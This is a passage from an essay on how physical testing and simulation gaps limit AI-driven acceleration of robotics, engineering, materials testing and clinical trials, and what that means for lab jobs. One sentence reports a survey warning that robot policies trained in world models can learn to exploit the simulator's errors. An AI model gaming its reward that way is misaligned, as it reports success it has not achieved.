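Here *a* stands for the accelerations, *M* describes the masses and their distribution, *c* covers gravity and the effects of existing motion, *τ* is mainly the forces from the motors, and *f* stands for the contact forces. *J*ᵀ converts each contact force into its effect on each joint.

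Contact forces are the hard part to simulate. How hard a finger presses on a mug depends on how both are moving, which depends on how hard the finger presses. With several fingers, every contact also affects the others. Computing exact forces for perfectly rigid objects with friction can take impractically long, so simulators approximate them. MuJoCo, for example, lets objects sink slightly into each other and then pushes them apart.

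Graphics processors can run thousands of copies of a scene at once because they are built to do the same arithmetic on many different numbers. In *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025), a modest gaming card ran 4,096 simulated vehicles together. Older systems calculated the physics on an ordinary processor and kept sending the results to a graphics processor for learning. Doing both on the graphics processor can cut training from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on one card, according to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025).

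Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, trained a policy for the LEAP Hand, the $2,000 hand without touch sensors, to turn a seven-centimetre cube to one requested orientation after another. The policy tried movements, and the training software gave it a numerical reward for good results and made the better-rewarded movements more likely. Training took 300 million steps, at 20 steps per simulated second:

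300,000,000 / 20 = 15,000,000 seconds, or about 174 days.

The simulation ran 8,192 copies of a robot hand at once on two gaming graphics cards. Each copy practised for about half an hour at roughly the speed of a real hand, which adds up to nearly half a year of continuous practice. The gain came from the number of hands, so a laboratory could do the same with 8,192 real ones, but it would need $16 million and enough people to pick up dropped cubes.

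On the physical hand, the policy reached a median of 3.5 orientations in a row before it dropped the cube or got stuck, with runs ranging from one to 27. Most often the cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm. Sometimes two fingers locked together, which Zakka and colleagues attribute to the cheap hardware bending.

### Practice under varied conditions

This loss of performance is an example of the simulation-to-reality gap. More careful measurement can narrow this gap but not close it. When OpenAI began training a robot hand in simulation, it explained that friction is hard to measure and changes as the robot wears.

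The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means training the policy under many different conditions instead of one best guess. Let *R*(*π*; *μ*, *m*, *d*) be the total reward that policy *π* earns when the friction is *μ*, the object's mass is *m* and the delay between command and movement is *d*. The software gives each of *N* simulated copies its own random values and looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

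*J*(*π*) = (1/*N*) Σ *R*(*π*; *μᵢ*, *mᵢ*, *dᵢ*).

A robot holding a 300-gram glass between two fingers shows why this helps. A policy trained only at a friction coefficient of 0.5, with a penalty for squeezing, learns to press with barely more than 3 newtons per finger, the minimum at that friction. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger needs 3.75 newtons, so the glass falls. A policy trained on values from 0.3 to 0.7 has to press with 5 newtons per finger to hold the glass at every value, which is also enough at 0.4. The true friction doesn't have to be known as long as it lies within the training range.

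Training on a wider range of simulated objects isn't always better. If the range includes soapy glasses and flimsy plastic cups, no single grip suits them all, and a policy with one fixed grip might get its best average score by failing on the slippery objects. A policy with some memory can do better by detecting that an object is slipping and changing its grip.

Randomisation also covers only what the programmers thought to vary. Zakka and colleagues varied the friction, the cube's mass and the motors' behaviour, and added errors of up to about two centimetres to the cube's reported position. In the last stage of training they sometimes replaced that position with a completely false one, because real cameras occasionally produce such errors.

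OpenAI's robot hand was a prominent early example of training in simulation. OpenAI had solved a Rubik's cube in simulation by July 2017, but a year later its physical hand could only turn a plain block. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) closed much of that gap by training in a range of simulated conditions that software made steadily harder. According to *Cube Controversy*, the policy had the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, and a standard algorithm chose which face to turn. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles.

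Seven years later, simulated practice is far cheaper, but robot hands still have difficulty manipulating objects. *DexLink* (2026) reports that policies trained only in simulation grasped and lifted four real objects, two of which were not in the training set. It describes the result, based on ten trials per object, as preliminary. Lifting a mug seems simpler than solving a Rubik's cube, but these policies had to handle unfamiliar shapes, while OpenAI's hand had practised with one object for simulated millennia.

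### Why walking transferred better

Training in simulation has worked much better for legs. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used one gaming graphics card to train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes. They varied friction, mass and delay, made the ground rough, and shoved the simulated robots every few seconds. After a longer training run on four larger graphics cards, a physical humanoid completed a dance of more than two minutes. Zakka and colleagues' four-legged robot recovered from a kick while moving at about two metres a second.

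Small errors matter more when a robot handles objects than when it walks. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, which stays still, and the manufacturer knows the weight and length of its legs. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can correct the error. A hand touches an object at several points, the object moves in response, and its weight and surface may be unknown. A finger that is a centimetre off can push a mug over instead of going through the handle. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, describe skilled handling as highly sensitive to errors in the simulated physics and in the robot's perception. They had some success on a catching task by simulating about ten variants of the object together, so that the policy learned movements suited to several possible outcomes at once.

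Simulation can also prepare robots for some tasks done by hand. Zakka and colleagues also trained an arm to push a foam yoga block into position, and it succeeded in 30 of 35 physical trials. Another arm picked up a small block in all 12 of its trials, although it could move only up, down and sideways. Both objects were rigid, and the contacts were simple. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) lists some manipulation, along with walking and docking, among the tasks that simulators can represent well enough, and gives non-rigid objects as an example of what they can't. Handling sealed cartons, as a hand packer does, is therefore much easier to practise in simulation than loosening a rusted screw, as a technician does, because the screw's friction may change halfway through a turn.

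*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) argues that researchers underrate simulation for robot hands, and that better models of motors and touch would help hands as much as earlier work helped robot legs. That could well happen, since physics can describe how a rigid mug behaves. But Ken Goldberg's doubts about simulating useful handwork still fit most of the results in 2026.

### Simulators learned from video

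A world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given movement. The robot's control policy responds to the predicted image, the world model predicts the next one, and so on. This lets developers simulate a task without specifying the physics, such as the friction of a sock.

Some simulators predict real robots' performance well. In *PlayWorld* (2026), the world model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with those of real robots (1 would be perfect). *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on tasks such as routing a rope, though its simulator slightly overestimated performance.

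World models did worse on a harder test. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five policies on 20 tasks in seven world models and compared the success rates with those from a conventional simulator. The best world model had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator, the next best had 0.26, and two had negative correlations. A second run of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with the first, so chance explains little of the shortfall. The *PlayWorld* test was probably easier because its policies ranged widely in ability, which makes them easier to tell apart.

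World models also tend to fail to predict when a policy will stop working. When Zhang and colleagues rotated a bottle by 20 degrees, one policy's success rate in the conventional simulator fell from 100% to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 420 such comparisons, the world models underestimated the change in success rate 95% of the time.

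Most of the errors world models make are optimistic. *GroundedDream* (2026) links this to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations, and finds that world models overrate weak policies the most. In *DreamTrue* (2026), ordinary world models showed finished tasks after failed grasps. Further training cut the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Contact is a problem for world models too. In *RoboWorld* (2026), scenes look stable until the robot touches an object, which may then disintegrate or change shape.

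These errors are more serious if a policy also trains inside the world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that such a policy can learn to exploit the errors. For example, if the world model shows a near miss as a successful grasp, training rewards near misses.

### How well simulated and real scores agree

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same policies in it and on real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) did this with five policies and nine matched tasks, in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. It measured how closely each simulator's ranking of the policies matched the real one, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. The three simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. A little extra training in the best simulator, to adapt the policies to its graphics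 and physics, raised its score to 0.88.

With only five policies, one swap between neighbours in the ranking lowers the score by 0.1, so small differences in score mean little. The causes of failure are more informative. On real robots, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes of layout. Only the best simulator reproduced that pattern. A company relying on one of the others might have spent months making its robot cope with rearranged tables when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

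RoboDojo, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra outscored the trained policies in simulation, also has 18 tasks for physical robots. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies in both settings and found that the rankings agreed only partly. The rank correlation between the average scores is about 0.58. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first of the ten in both settings. InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation but second on real robots, and without it the correlation would be 0.77. DM0 moved so erratically on real arms that people had to watch it closely, whereas in simulation such jitter only lowers the score.

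The simulated and real tasks in RoboDojo are different, so their results were unlikely to match perfectly. Expert human operators completed 76% of the simulated attempts and all of the real ones, which suggests that the simulated tasks are harder or the controls more awkward. The physical tests were surprisingly quick, with all 180 trials of one policy taking less than three and a half hours, including resetting the scene. For tasks this short, simulation saves far more time in training than in testing.

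Simulated results agree more closely with real ones when researchers build the simulated scene from images of the real one. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with the three kinds of policy ranked correctly on both, but its simulated success rates were too low. Such a simulation is good enough for choosing between two policies, but a restaurant that wants to know how many glasses a robot will break in a week needs the actual rate.

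### Crashes, wings and airflow

For decades, engineers have used simulation to reduce physical testing of products. Crash simulation software divides a car's body into millions of small pieces and calculates how each one bends and pushes on its neighbours, in steps of about a millionth of a second.

Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School has described a BMW project on side impacts that simulated 91 crashes and then built two prototypes to check the result. Protection improved by about 30%, and the two real crashes took longer and cost more than all the simulated ones. In the simulations, the pillar behind the front door kept folding near its base. Reinforcing the base made matters worse, because the pillar then folded higher up, closer to the passenger's chest and head, so the team weakened the base instead. It might have missed this solution with only a handful of prototypes.

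Aircraft makers have similarly cut physical testing of airflow. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. Its commercial aircraft division ran between 100 and 200 airflow simulations in 1973 and more than 20,000 in 2002. Greater experience with wings probably accounts for part of the drop in wind-tunnel testing. Still, testing 11 wings takes far fewer model-makers and tunnel crews than testing 77, so most of the testing work can disappear even if a product still needs physical tests.

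The remaining tests are needed because simulations can still be wrong. Airflow simulations are reliable when air follows the wing smoothly, as it does at cruising speed, but much less so near a stall, when the flow breaks away in turbulent eddies. Aviation authorities therefore still want a pilot to stall the actual aircraft. Structural models can also be inaccurate. In 2009, gauges on a 787 undergoing ground tests showed more strain where the wings join the body than Boeing's models had predicted. Boeing had to reinforce the joint, which delayed the first flight by about six months.

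US rules for large aircraft let a manufacturer show strength by calculation alone only for the kind of structure on which "experience has shown this method to be reliable." Otherwise, it must test the structure. Airbus used both methods for the A380's wing. A wing must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and in 2006 the A380's test wing broke at about 1.45 times that load. The test had shown that the calculations were accurate to within a few per cent, and the European regulator accepted calculations for a strengthened design without asking Airbus to break another wing.

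Car regulators also have reason to prefer physical tests because they can run them without relying on the manufacturer. The US road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and drive it into a wall. It would find it much harder to check a manufacturer's computer model, which has several million pieces and represents the car as designed, not as the factory welded it. Euro NCAP, which awards European safety ratings, has started to use manufacturers' simulations for some side impacts, but it checks the models against physical tests first.

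### Checking the simulator

Relying on simulation is somewhat circular, because the evidence that a simulator can replace physical tests has to come from physical tests. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulated rankings against reality for only three policies on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate, because a broader check would have required the real-world evaluations that the simulation was meant to replace.

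A few physical trials can sometimes correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real run with simulated runs from almost the same starting position. In its simplest form, this kind of correction is

estimated real success = simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. Subtracting that 8-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%. If the simulated and real results differed in ten of the pairs, this estimate is about as precise as one from 220 real trials, but if they differed in 30, it is less precise than an estimate from the 100 real trials alone.

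The circularity matters little when a cheap physical trial comes next. Seo and colleagues describe a routine of training a policy in simulation, trying it on the robot, correcting the simulator and training again. A bad simulator wastes only an afternoon, because testing on the robot soon reveals its errors. The circularity also matters little when the new case closely resembles cases that people have already measured. The US has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies heavily on simulation to judge whether its ageing stockpile still works, but it can check those simulations against more than 1,000 earlier explosions.

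It is decisive when the simulation is the last check before people rely on the result, and the design or the conditions are new. Rare failures are especially difficult. A simulator that is right 99% of the time works very well for comparing robots that fail half their attempts, but it can't show that a robot will crack a gas valve less than once in 10,000 repairs. The test engineer with the pump seal has a similar problem. Software can calculate within minutes how a seal made of familiar rubber will bend and heat up. But predicting how long a new rubber will last requires its rate of wear, which somebody has to measure by running the rubber against a turning shaft and waiting for it to wear.

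## Why physical experiments set the pace of some work

Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturing, animal tests and human trials took nearly all the time in between, so a computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Even the two-day design depended on years of earlier laboratory work on related viruses.

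Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking, so an engineer testing how long a rubber seal lasts still has to wait for it to wear out. Two well-known versions of this argument come from people who disagree sharply about how soon AI will change the world.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or one more machine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He uses the analogy of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

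In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines that companies build an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. He lists five things that would still limit it. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Sometimes the data don't exist, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even vastly more computing power would extend predictions only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts, and the laws of physics permanently rule out others.

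Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal tests. He forecasts that it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could deliver 100 years' worth in a single year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times, but he is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10 years. He evidently thinks physical experiments impose a minimum delay, after which many projects could finish at once.

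*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) interprets Amodei's forecast differently, as a case of Amdahl's law. It supposes that 90% of scientific labour is routine and that the other 10% is insight, which has to come one step at a time. Science could then go at most ten times faster, and only if the routine work took no time. If routine work goes ten times faster, which the paper considers plausible, science goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress takes 19 years. The paper also counts running laboratory tests as work that AI can speed up, whereas Amodei thinks that some of those tests have a fixed duration.

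### Narayanan and Kapoor on learning from use

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. They divide technological change into invention, product development, early adoption and the slower adaptation of laws and organisations. Developers learn from each stage what to fix in the earlier ones, so they can't complete all four stages in a laboratory.

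According to Second Thoughts, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed three hours to become better than any human player. Waymo's engineers needed about two decades to develop self-driving cars because they had to try each improvement on real roads. Skipping such trials is risky. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

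Narayanan and Kapoor also see "hard limits" on how fast anyone can learn from experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, because such experiments have social costs. They add that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale them up rapidly. This is partly a recommendation, which a government could ignore by allowing riskier trials, but allowing them would not shorten the time a bone takes to heal.

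In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they don't expect self-improving AI to remove these limits, because many lie outside the AI system and the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore expect slow effects even if AI's abilities grow quickly, so an impressive new model doesn't count against their view.

### Fields where a computer can check the answer

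In mathematics, no physical test interrupts the work. One long-standing problem is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and any point can be reached from any other within a set number of steps. Mathematicians keep a table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. A computer can check a new record just by counting points, links and steps.

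In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory found 192 new records in that table between January and 7 October 2026, covering 80 of the 126 versions. The rise coincided with the arrival of AI systems that search for such answers, but the older entries are incomplete and he does not claim that AI caused the rise. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify many of the proofs line by line.

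Other fields could speed up in the same way if researchers could check results as easily, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). In software, a program can test in seconds whether a sorting routine puts a list in order, but finding out whether customers like a new shopping site takes weeks of watching them use it.

DeBardeleben argues that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model", however well the model reasons. He agrees up to a point with the objection that a very capable AI would make checking easier along with everything else, because it should also be good at deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

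### Rounds and cycle time

A simple model separates the parts of a project that AI can shorten. Suppose that a project takes *N* rounds, and that each round involves a time *t* for thinking and a time *p* for physical work. The cycle time is *t* + *p*, and the whole project takes

*T* = *N*(*t* + *p*).

If AI makes the thinking *S* times faster, the project takes *N*(*t*/*S* + *p*). However large *S* becomes, the speedup can't exceed

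(*t* + *p*)/*p* = 1/(1 − *f*),

where *f* is the share of each round that consists of thinking. This is Amdahl's law again, but it applies only while the number of rounds stays the same.

For example, an engineer developing a pump seal with a more difficult design than the earlier one expects to need six rounds. Each round takes ten weeks: two to design the seal, one to make it, six to test it on the rig and one to analyze the results. The physical steps, making and testing the seal, take seven of those weeks.

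| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Instant thinking | 6 | 7 | 42 | 1.4 |
| Half the rounds | 3 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3 | 7 | 21 | 2.9 |

Thinking takes 30% of each round, the same share that Duraisamy assumed for aviation, so instant thinking would again make the work at most about 1.4 times as fast. Halving the number of rounds would save more time, even if people still thought at their usual speed. An employer should therefore care more about whether an AI's designs are good than about how quickly it produces them.

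In the model, a tenfold speedup would mean finishing the project in six weeks, but making and testing a single seal takes seven. An AI that got the design right the first time would still miss the target unless somebody found a shorter test.

### Choosing tests and running several at once

Suppose an engineer wants to find the highest pressure at which a seal lasts 1,000 hours, and there are 64 possible answers. Testing the pressures one at a time could take more than a year for every ten pressures. If the engineer always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result rules out half the possibilities, so six tests are enough (2⁶ = 64). If each test gives only a pass or fail, and there is no reason to favour one answer over another, no method can guarantee finding the answer in fewer tests. Good engineers already know this method, so an AI would gain no advantage over them by using it.

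An AI could do better by starting with a good guess, or by measuring more than whether the seal passed. Measuring wear in several places might show why the seal failed and save a round of testing. Amodei expects AI to help by learning more from the first experiments and narrowing down the later ones. But researchers mostly publish their successes, and *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that this leaves AI models with little information about the conditions in which experiments fail. A company's own records of failed seals could help its AI make a much better first guess.

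Running tests side by side also saves time. Seven rigs at seven different pressures divide the 64 possibilities into eight groups of eight, and a second round of seven tests finds the answer. With 63 rigs, one round is enough. If each round takes seven weeks, the engineer waits 42 weeks with one rig, 14 weeks with seven, and seven weeks with 63. But the number of seals someone has to make and fit rises from six to 14 to 63.

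Parallel tests help less when each design depends on what went wrong with the last one. If the first seal fails because of an unexpected crack at its edge, the other 62 designs tested alongside it may all lack a fix. Many short tests also can't always replace one long test. Running 1,000 seals for an hour each reveals manufacturing defects that cause early failures, but it can't show what happens to a seal after 1,000 hours of rubbing against a shaft.

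Choosing what to test also matters because equipment is scarce. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The laboratory has the budget to make six and enough instrument time for two. Buying more instruments would ease that shortage, but it would not shorten the hours each specimen has to spend inside one.

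### Quicker measurements

The engineer might not have to wait for the seal to leak. A precise gauge could measure how much rubber has worn away after 100 hours, and if the seal wore at a steady rate, multiplying by ten would predict the wear at 1,000 hours. But a new seal may wear quickly while it beds in and then slow down, or wear slowly for months and suddenly tear. The short measurement is reliable only if somebody has run similar seals until they failed and compared their early wear with the outcome.

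Clinical trials can be shortened by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for a slower outcome, as bone density can for fractures. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* cites a study of cancer research which found that US regulators accepted quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, which the study attributed to the shorter trials. Getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mostly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much incentive to pay for combining them. AI could analyse the combined data faster, but the companies would still have to agree to share them.

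Relying on a bad surrogate, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predict sudden death. A large trial then compared two of the drugs with placebos. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Without the longer trial, doctors would have judged the drugs a success because they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

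### Accelerated ageing

Engineers can also make a material age faster. Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, including those that turn rubber hard and brittle. The Arrhenius relation gives the rate of a reaction as

*k* = *A* exp(−*E*/*RT*).

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *A* is a constant for the reaction, and *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need in order to react. Dividing the rate at the oven's temperature *T*₂ by the rate at the service temperature *T*₁ gives the acceleration factor:

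exp[(*E*/*R*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)].

If a rubber seal operates at 40 °C and the reaction that ages it has an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, the seal ages about 140 times as fast in an oven at 100 °C. Twenty-six days in the oven therefore age it about as much as ten years of use. Manufacturers routinely rely on such tests.

However, the result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 60 kilojoules per mole, the factor is only about 41, and the 26 days represent less than three years of service. To measure the activation energy, the engineer has to age samples at several temperatures, including some low enough to make the test slow. For some rubbers, the activation energy is lower at ordinary temperatures than in a hot oven, so a short, hot test overestimates how long they will last.

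The relation is also unreliable when heat causes a different change from the one that happens in normal use. A plastic part may melt in the oven when it would only have become brittle in use. In a thick piece of rubber, the hot surface can use up oxygen before any reaches the middle, so the inside ages less than it would over ten years in a pump.

A seal that fails through friction needs a different kind of accelerated test. Engineers could double the shaft's speed to try to halve the test time. But a faster shaft heats the rubber, and it may also drag more liquid under the seal, which reduces wear. Engineers also have to measure whether these two effects cancel out.

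### Tests that stay slow

Tests for metal fatigue show how much an experiment can be sped up. Fatigue can crack a metal part under a load it has already carried millions of times. Applying a load a billion times takes 231 days at 50 cycles a second, but about 14 hours on machines that vibrate a small specimen 20,000 times a second. The faster test can overheat the metal, though, and it gives salt water almost no time to corrode a crack, so it is a poor guide to how a part will hold up at sea.

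Testing the durability of a whole aeroplane can take years. From 2005, engineers in Dresden put an Airbus A380 airframe through 47,500 simulated flights, two and a half times as many as an A380 was likely to make in 25 years. They saved time by leaving out most of the cruising, when the loads hardly change, but the test still took more than two years. Tests of hot steel under a steady load can take even longer, because the steel stretches gradually over decades. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science began one such test in 1969 and kept the specimen under load for more than 40 years.

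Farmers in Britain sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer. Breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year in glasshouses with 22 hours of light a day, which makes crossing plants much faster. A glasshouse can't show how much a variety will yield in a wet spring or whether it will resist next year's strain of rust, so a new variety still needs at least two years of official field trials. Breeders can plant in many places in the same year, or get a second season by planting in the southern hemisphere, but neither shortens the wait for a disease that takes five harvests to build up in the soil.

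The most direct dispute is over clinical trials. In a 2026 interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replies that a drug with a better chance of success doesn't necessarily need a shorter trial. Her best evidence is osteoporosis, which researchers can study in an unusually reliable rat model. About 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But these trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough to occur. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

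In his essay, Amodei suggests that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and a small benefit takes a large study to detect. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture. With 500 people in each group, researchers would expect ten fractures without the drug and none with it after one year, which would be convincing evidence of benefit.

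A one-year trial of an osteoporosis drug would not be convincing evidence of safety. Bisphosphonates, a common class of these drugs, occasionally cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone, mostly after several years of use, so a one-year trial would probably have missed them. The Covid-19 trials that Amodei cites were quick partly because cases accumulated fast in the pandemic, an advantage that osteoporosis researchers lack. Pfizer's trial had over 43,000 participants, and 170 of them fell ill within a few months, 162 of whom had received the placebo.

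Some of the delay in trials comes from recruitment and approval rather than biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that AI can help find suitable patients by searching medical records. Teslo reports that, according to people in the industry, early trials start about twice as fast in Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most of them without a separate review by the national regulator. Reducing these delays would still leave the three to five years of waiting for fractures.

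### Critics who expect much faster progress

Other forecasters think such limits matter much less. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from 2025, expects a century of technological progress in ten years "even under conservative assumptions", partly because the amount of thinking AI models do grows more than twentyfold each year. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, suggests 300 years' worth in a decade, arguing that AI would make the best possible use of scarce physical labour and replace many experiments with simulations. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, making their claims about what it can't do irrelevant.

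Twenty times as much thinking doesn't speed up the test of a seal that is already on the rig. But the critics are right that intelligence can shorten the physical part of a round as well as the thinking. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers adapted from the immune system of bacteria. They had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Slow experiments don't explain most of that delay. Once somebody had the idea, it made many other experiments quicker.

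Duraisamy notes that working out one protein's shape used to take a whole doctoral thesis, and that AlphaFold, an AI system, now predicts it in seconds. But he estimates that the measurements AlphaFold learned from took about 100,000 doctoral students' years of work. So AI can replace an enormous number of experiments when people have already done enough similar ones.

Part of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes how long a project takes from how many projects finish each year. A company that runs 100 seal projects at once still waits 21 weeks, but it gets 100 new seals instead of one. Measured by finished projects, progress could be a hundred times faster, as long as the projects don't depend on each other's results. Amodei believes most of the big discoveries in biology are independent in this way. A century of progress in a decade could therefore happen even if nobody can speed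 up the tests, but it would need many more test rigs, laboratories and trial patients.

### Why a slow test doesn't need a person

A slow test can require little human work. The Japanese steel specimen hung under its load for four decades without anyone having to hold it. For the pump seal, suppose that in each round a machinist spends 16 hours making the seal, and a technician spends four hours fitting it, ten minutes a day checking the rig during the six-week test, and four hours removing the seal. That is 31 hours of work in seven weeks. Extending the test to 12 weeks would add only seven hours of work for the technician, or none if a camera and a pressure gauge did the checking.

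A long test protects a job only if a person has to do the work around it for some other reason. The reason people mention most is handling. Somebody has to cut the seal, fit it and clean the rig, and robots are still bad at much of this. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. In his account of AI-led biology, the AI either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. A technician who takes instructions from the AI keeps the job but loses most of the say in what to test.

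The difficulty of handling materials is a strong reason why this work resists automation in 2026, but this is the same argument as the one about manual skill, and it is somewhat weaker where tests are slow. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model in Leet and colleagues' tests on physical arms, took more than eight minutes per subtask. If fitting a seal involved 40 subtasks of that length, the robot would need over five hours, which is far too slow for a packing line but hardly noticeable before a six-week test. Mistakes matter more, however, because a crooked seal can waste the whole six weeks, so the robot has to be very reliable.

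The need to diagnose odd results protects jobs less than it seems to. DeBardeleben says that scientists have to judge whether an instrument is behaving normally, whether a specimen is typical and whether a strange reading deserves attention, and he thinks automation will not remove the need for people who understand these things. But he also assumes that AI is better than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done with a computer, and much of diagnosis is reasoning about readings on a screen. People are still useful for going to look, smelling burnt rubber or feeling that a shaft is loose, though extra cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would do some of this.

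*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI as a collaborator and leaves at least one part of the work to human scientists, such as choosing the problem, running the instruments or interpreting the results. This arrangement would not necessarily protect many jobs, since a laboratory could fit the description with a single scientist choosing the problems and machines doing everything else.

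Tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and have never written down, gives somewhat better protection. A technician may know that one rig reads high in cold weather, or that seals from a certain supplier need an extra day to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations hold a lot of knowledge like this, and an AI can't learn it from the internet. But an AI can learn it from good records or by running the rigs itself, and a company can then copy what the AI has learned to every other site. Tacit knowledge also protects experienced technicians more than people choosing a career. DeBardeleben worries that AI is likely to take over the routine work through which newcomers acquire their judgement, and he wants laboratories to preserve some of that work for training.

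Responsibility is the most durable of these reasons because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. DeBardeleben argues that an AI can control an experiment but can't be answerable for it as a person or institution can. If a seal fails and a pump sprays acid over a worker, a court will want to know who approved the experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. But one engineer can legally sign for 50 rigs, and most of that work happens at a desk. The need for a responsible person would therefore keep some senior engineers employed but do little to protect the jobs of the people who fit the seals.

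Slow feedback can also protect jobs indirectly, by delaying the robots that would replace workers. Waymo's long road trials gave taxi drivers years of extra work, and a company that wanted to sell a boiler-repair robot would need trials too. To be 95% confident that the robot cracks a gas valve less than once in 10,000 repairs, it would have to do about 30,000 repairs without the robot cracking one. A single robot doing five repairs a day would need more than 16 years, but 100 robots would need only 60 days. The delay would then depend mainly on how many households let an unproven machine work on their gas supply. Each robot would probably also need a technician beside it for those 60 days.

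## Automated laboratories and the people still in them

Laboratory work involves handling samples and waiting for experiments to finish, two features that are supposed to protect physical jobs from automation. In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines do most of the handling. Some of these laboratories have published detailed accounts of their work, including the tasks people still had to do.

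### How the software chooses an experiment

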